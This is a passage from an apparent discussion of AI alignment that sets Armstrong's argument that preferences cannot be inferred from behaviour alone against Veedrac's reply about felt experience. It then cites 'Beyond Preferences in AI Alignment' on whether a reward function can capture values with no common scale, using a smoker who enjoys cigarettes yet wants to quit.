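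Armstrong answered that a generic outside observer would not find any specific set of preferences in us, but that preferences in a subjective sense are enough, since we can define them through empathy and reflection. Armstrong and Veedrac are partly discussing different evidence, because the observer in the impossibility result sees only behaviour, while Veedrac's observer also knows how things feel. If feelings are facts, Veedrac's observer can reject the account in which people hate everything they do.

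Those facts might still not settle what to do for someone. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* questions whether a reward function can represent human values at all, partly because some values may have no common scale. The smoker may enjoy every cigarette and also sincerely wish to quit. An observer who could feel both would still have to decide which one a machine should serve.
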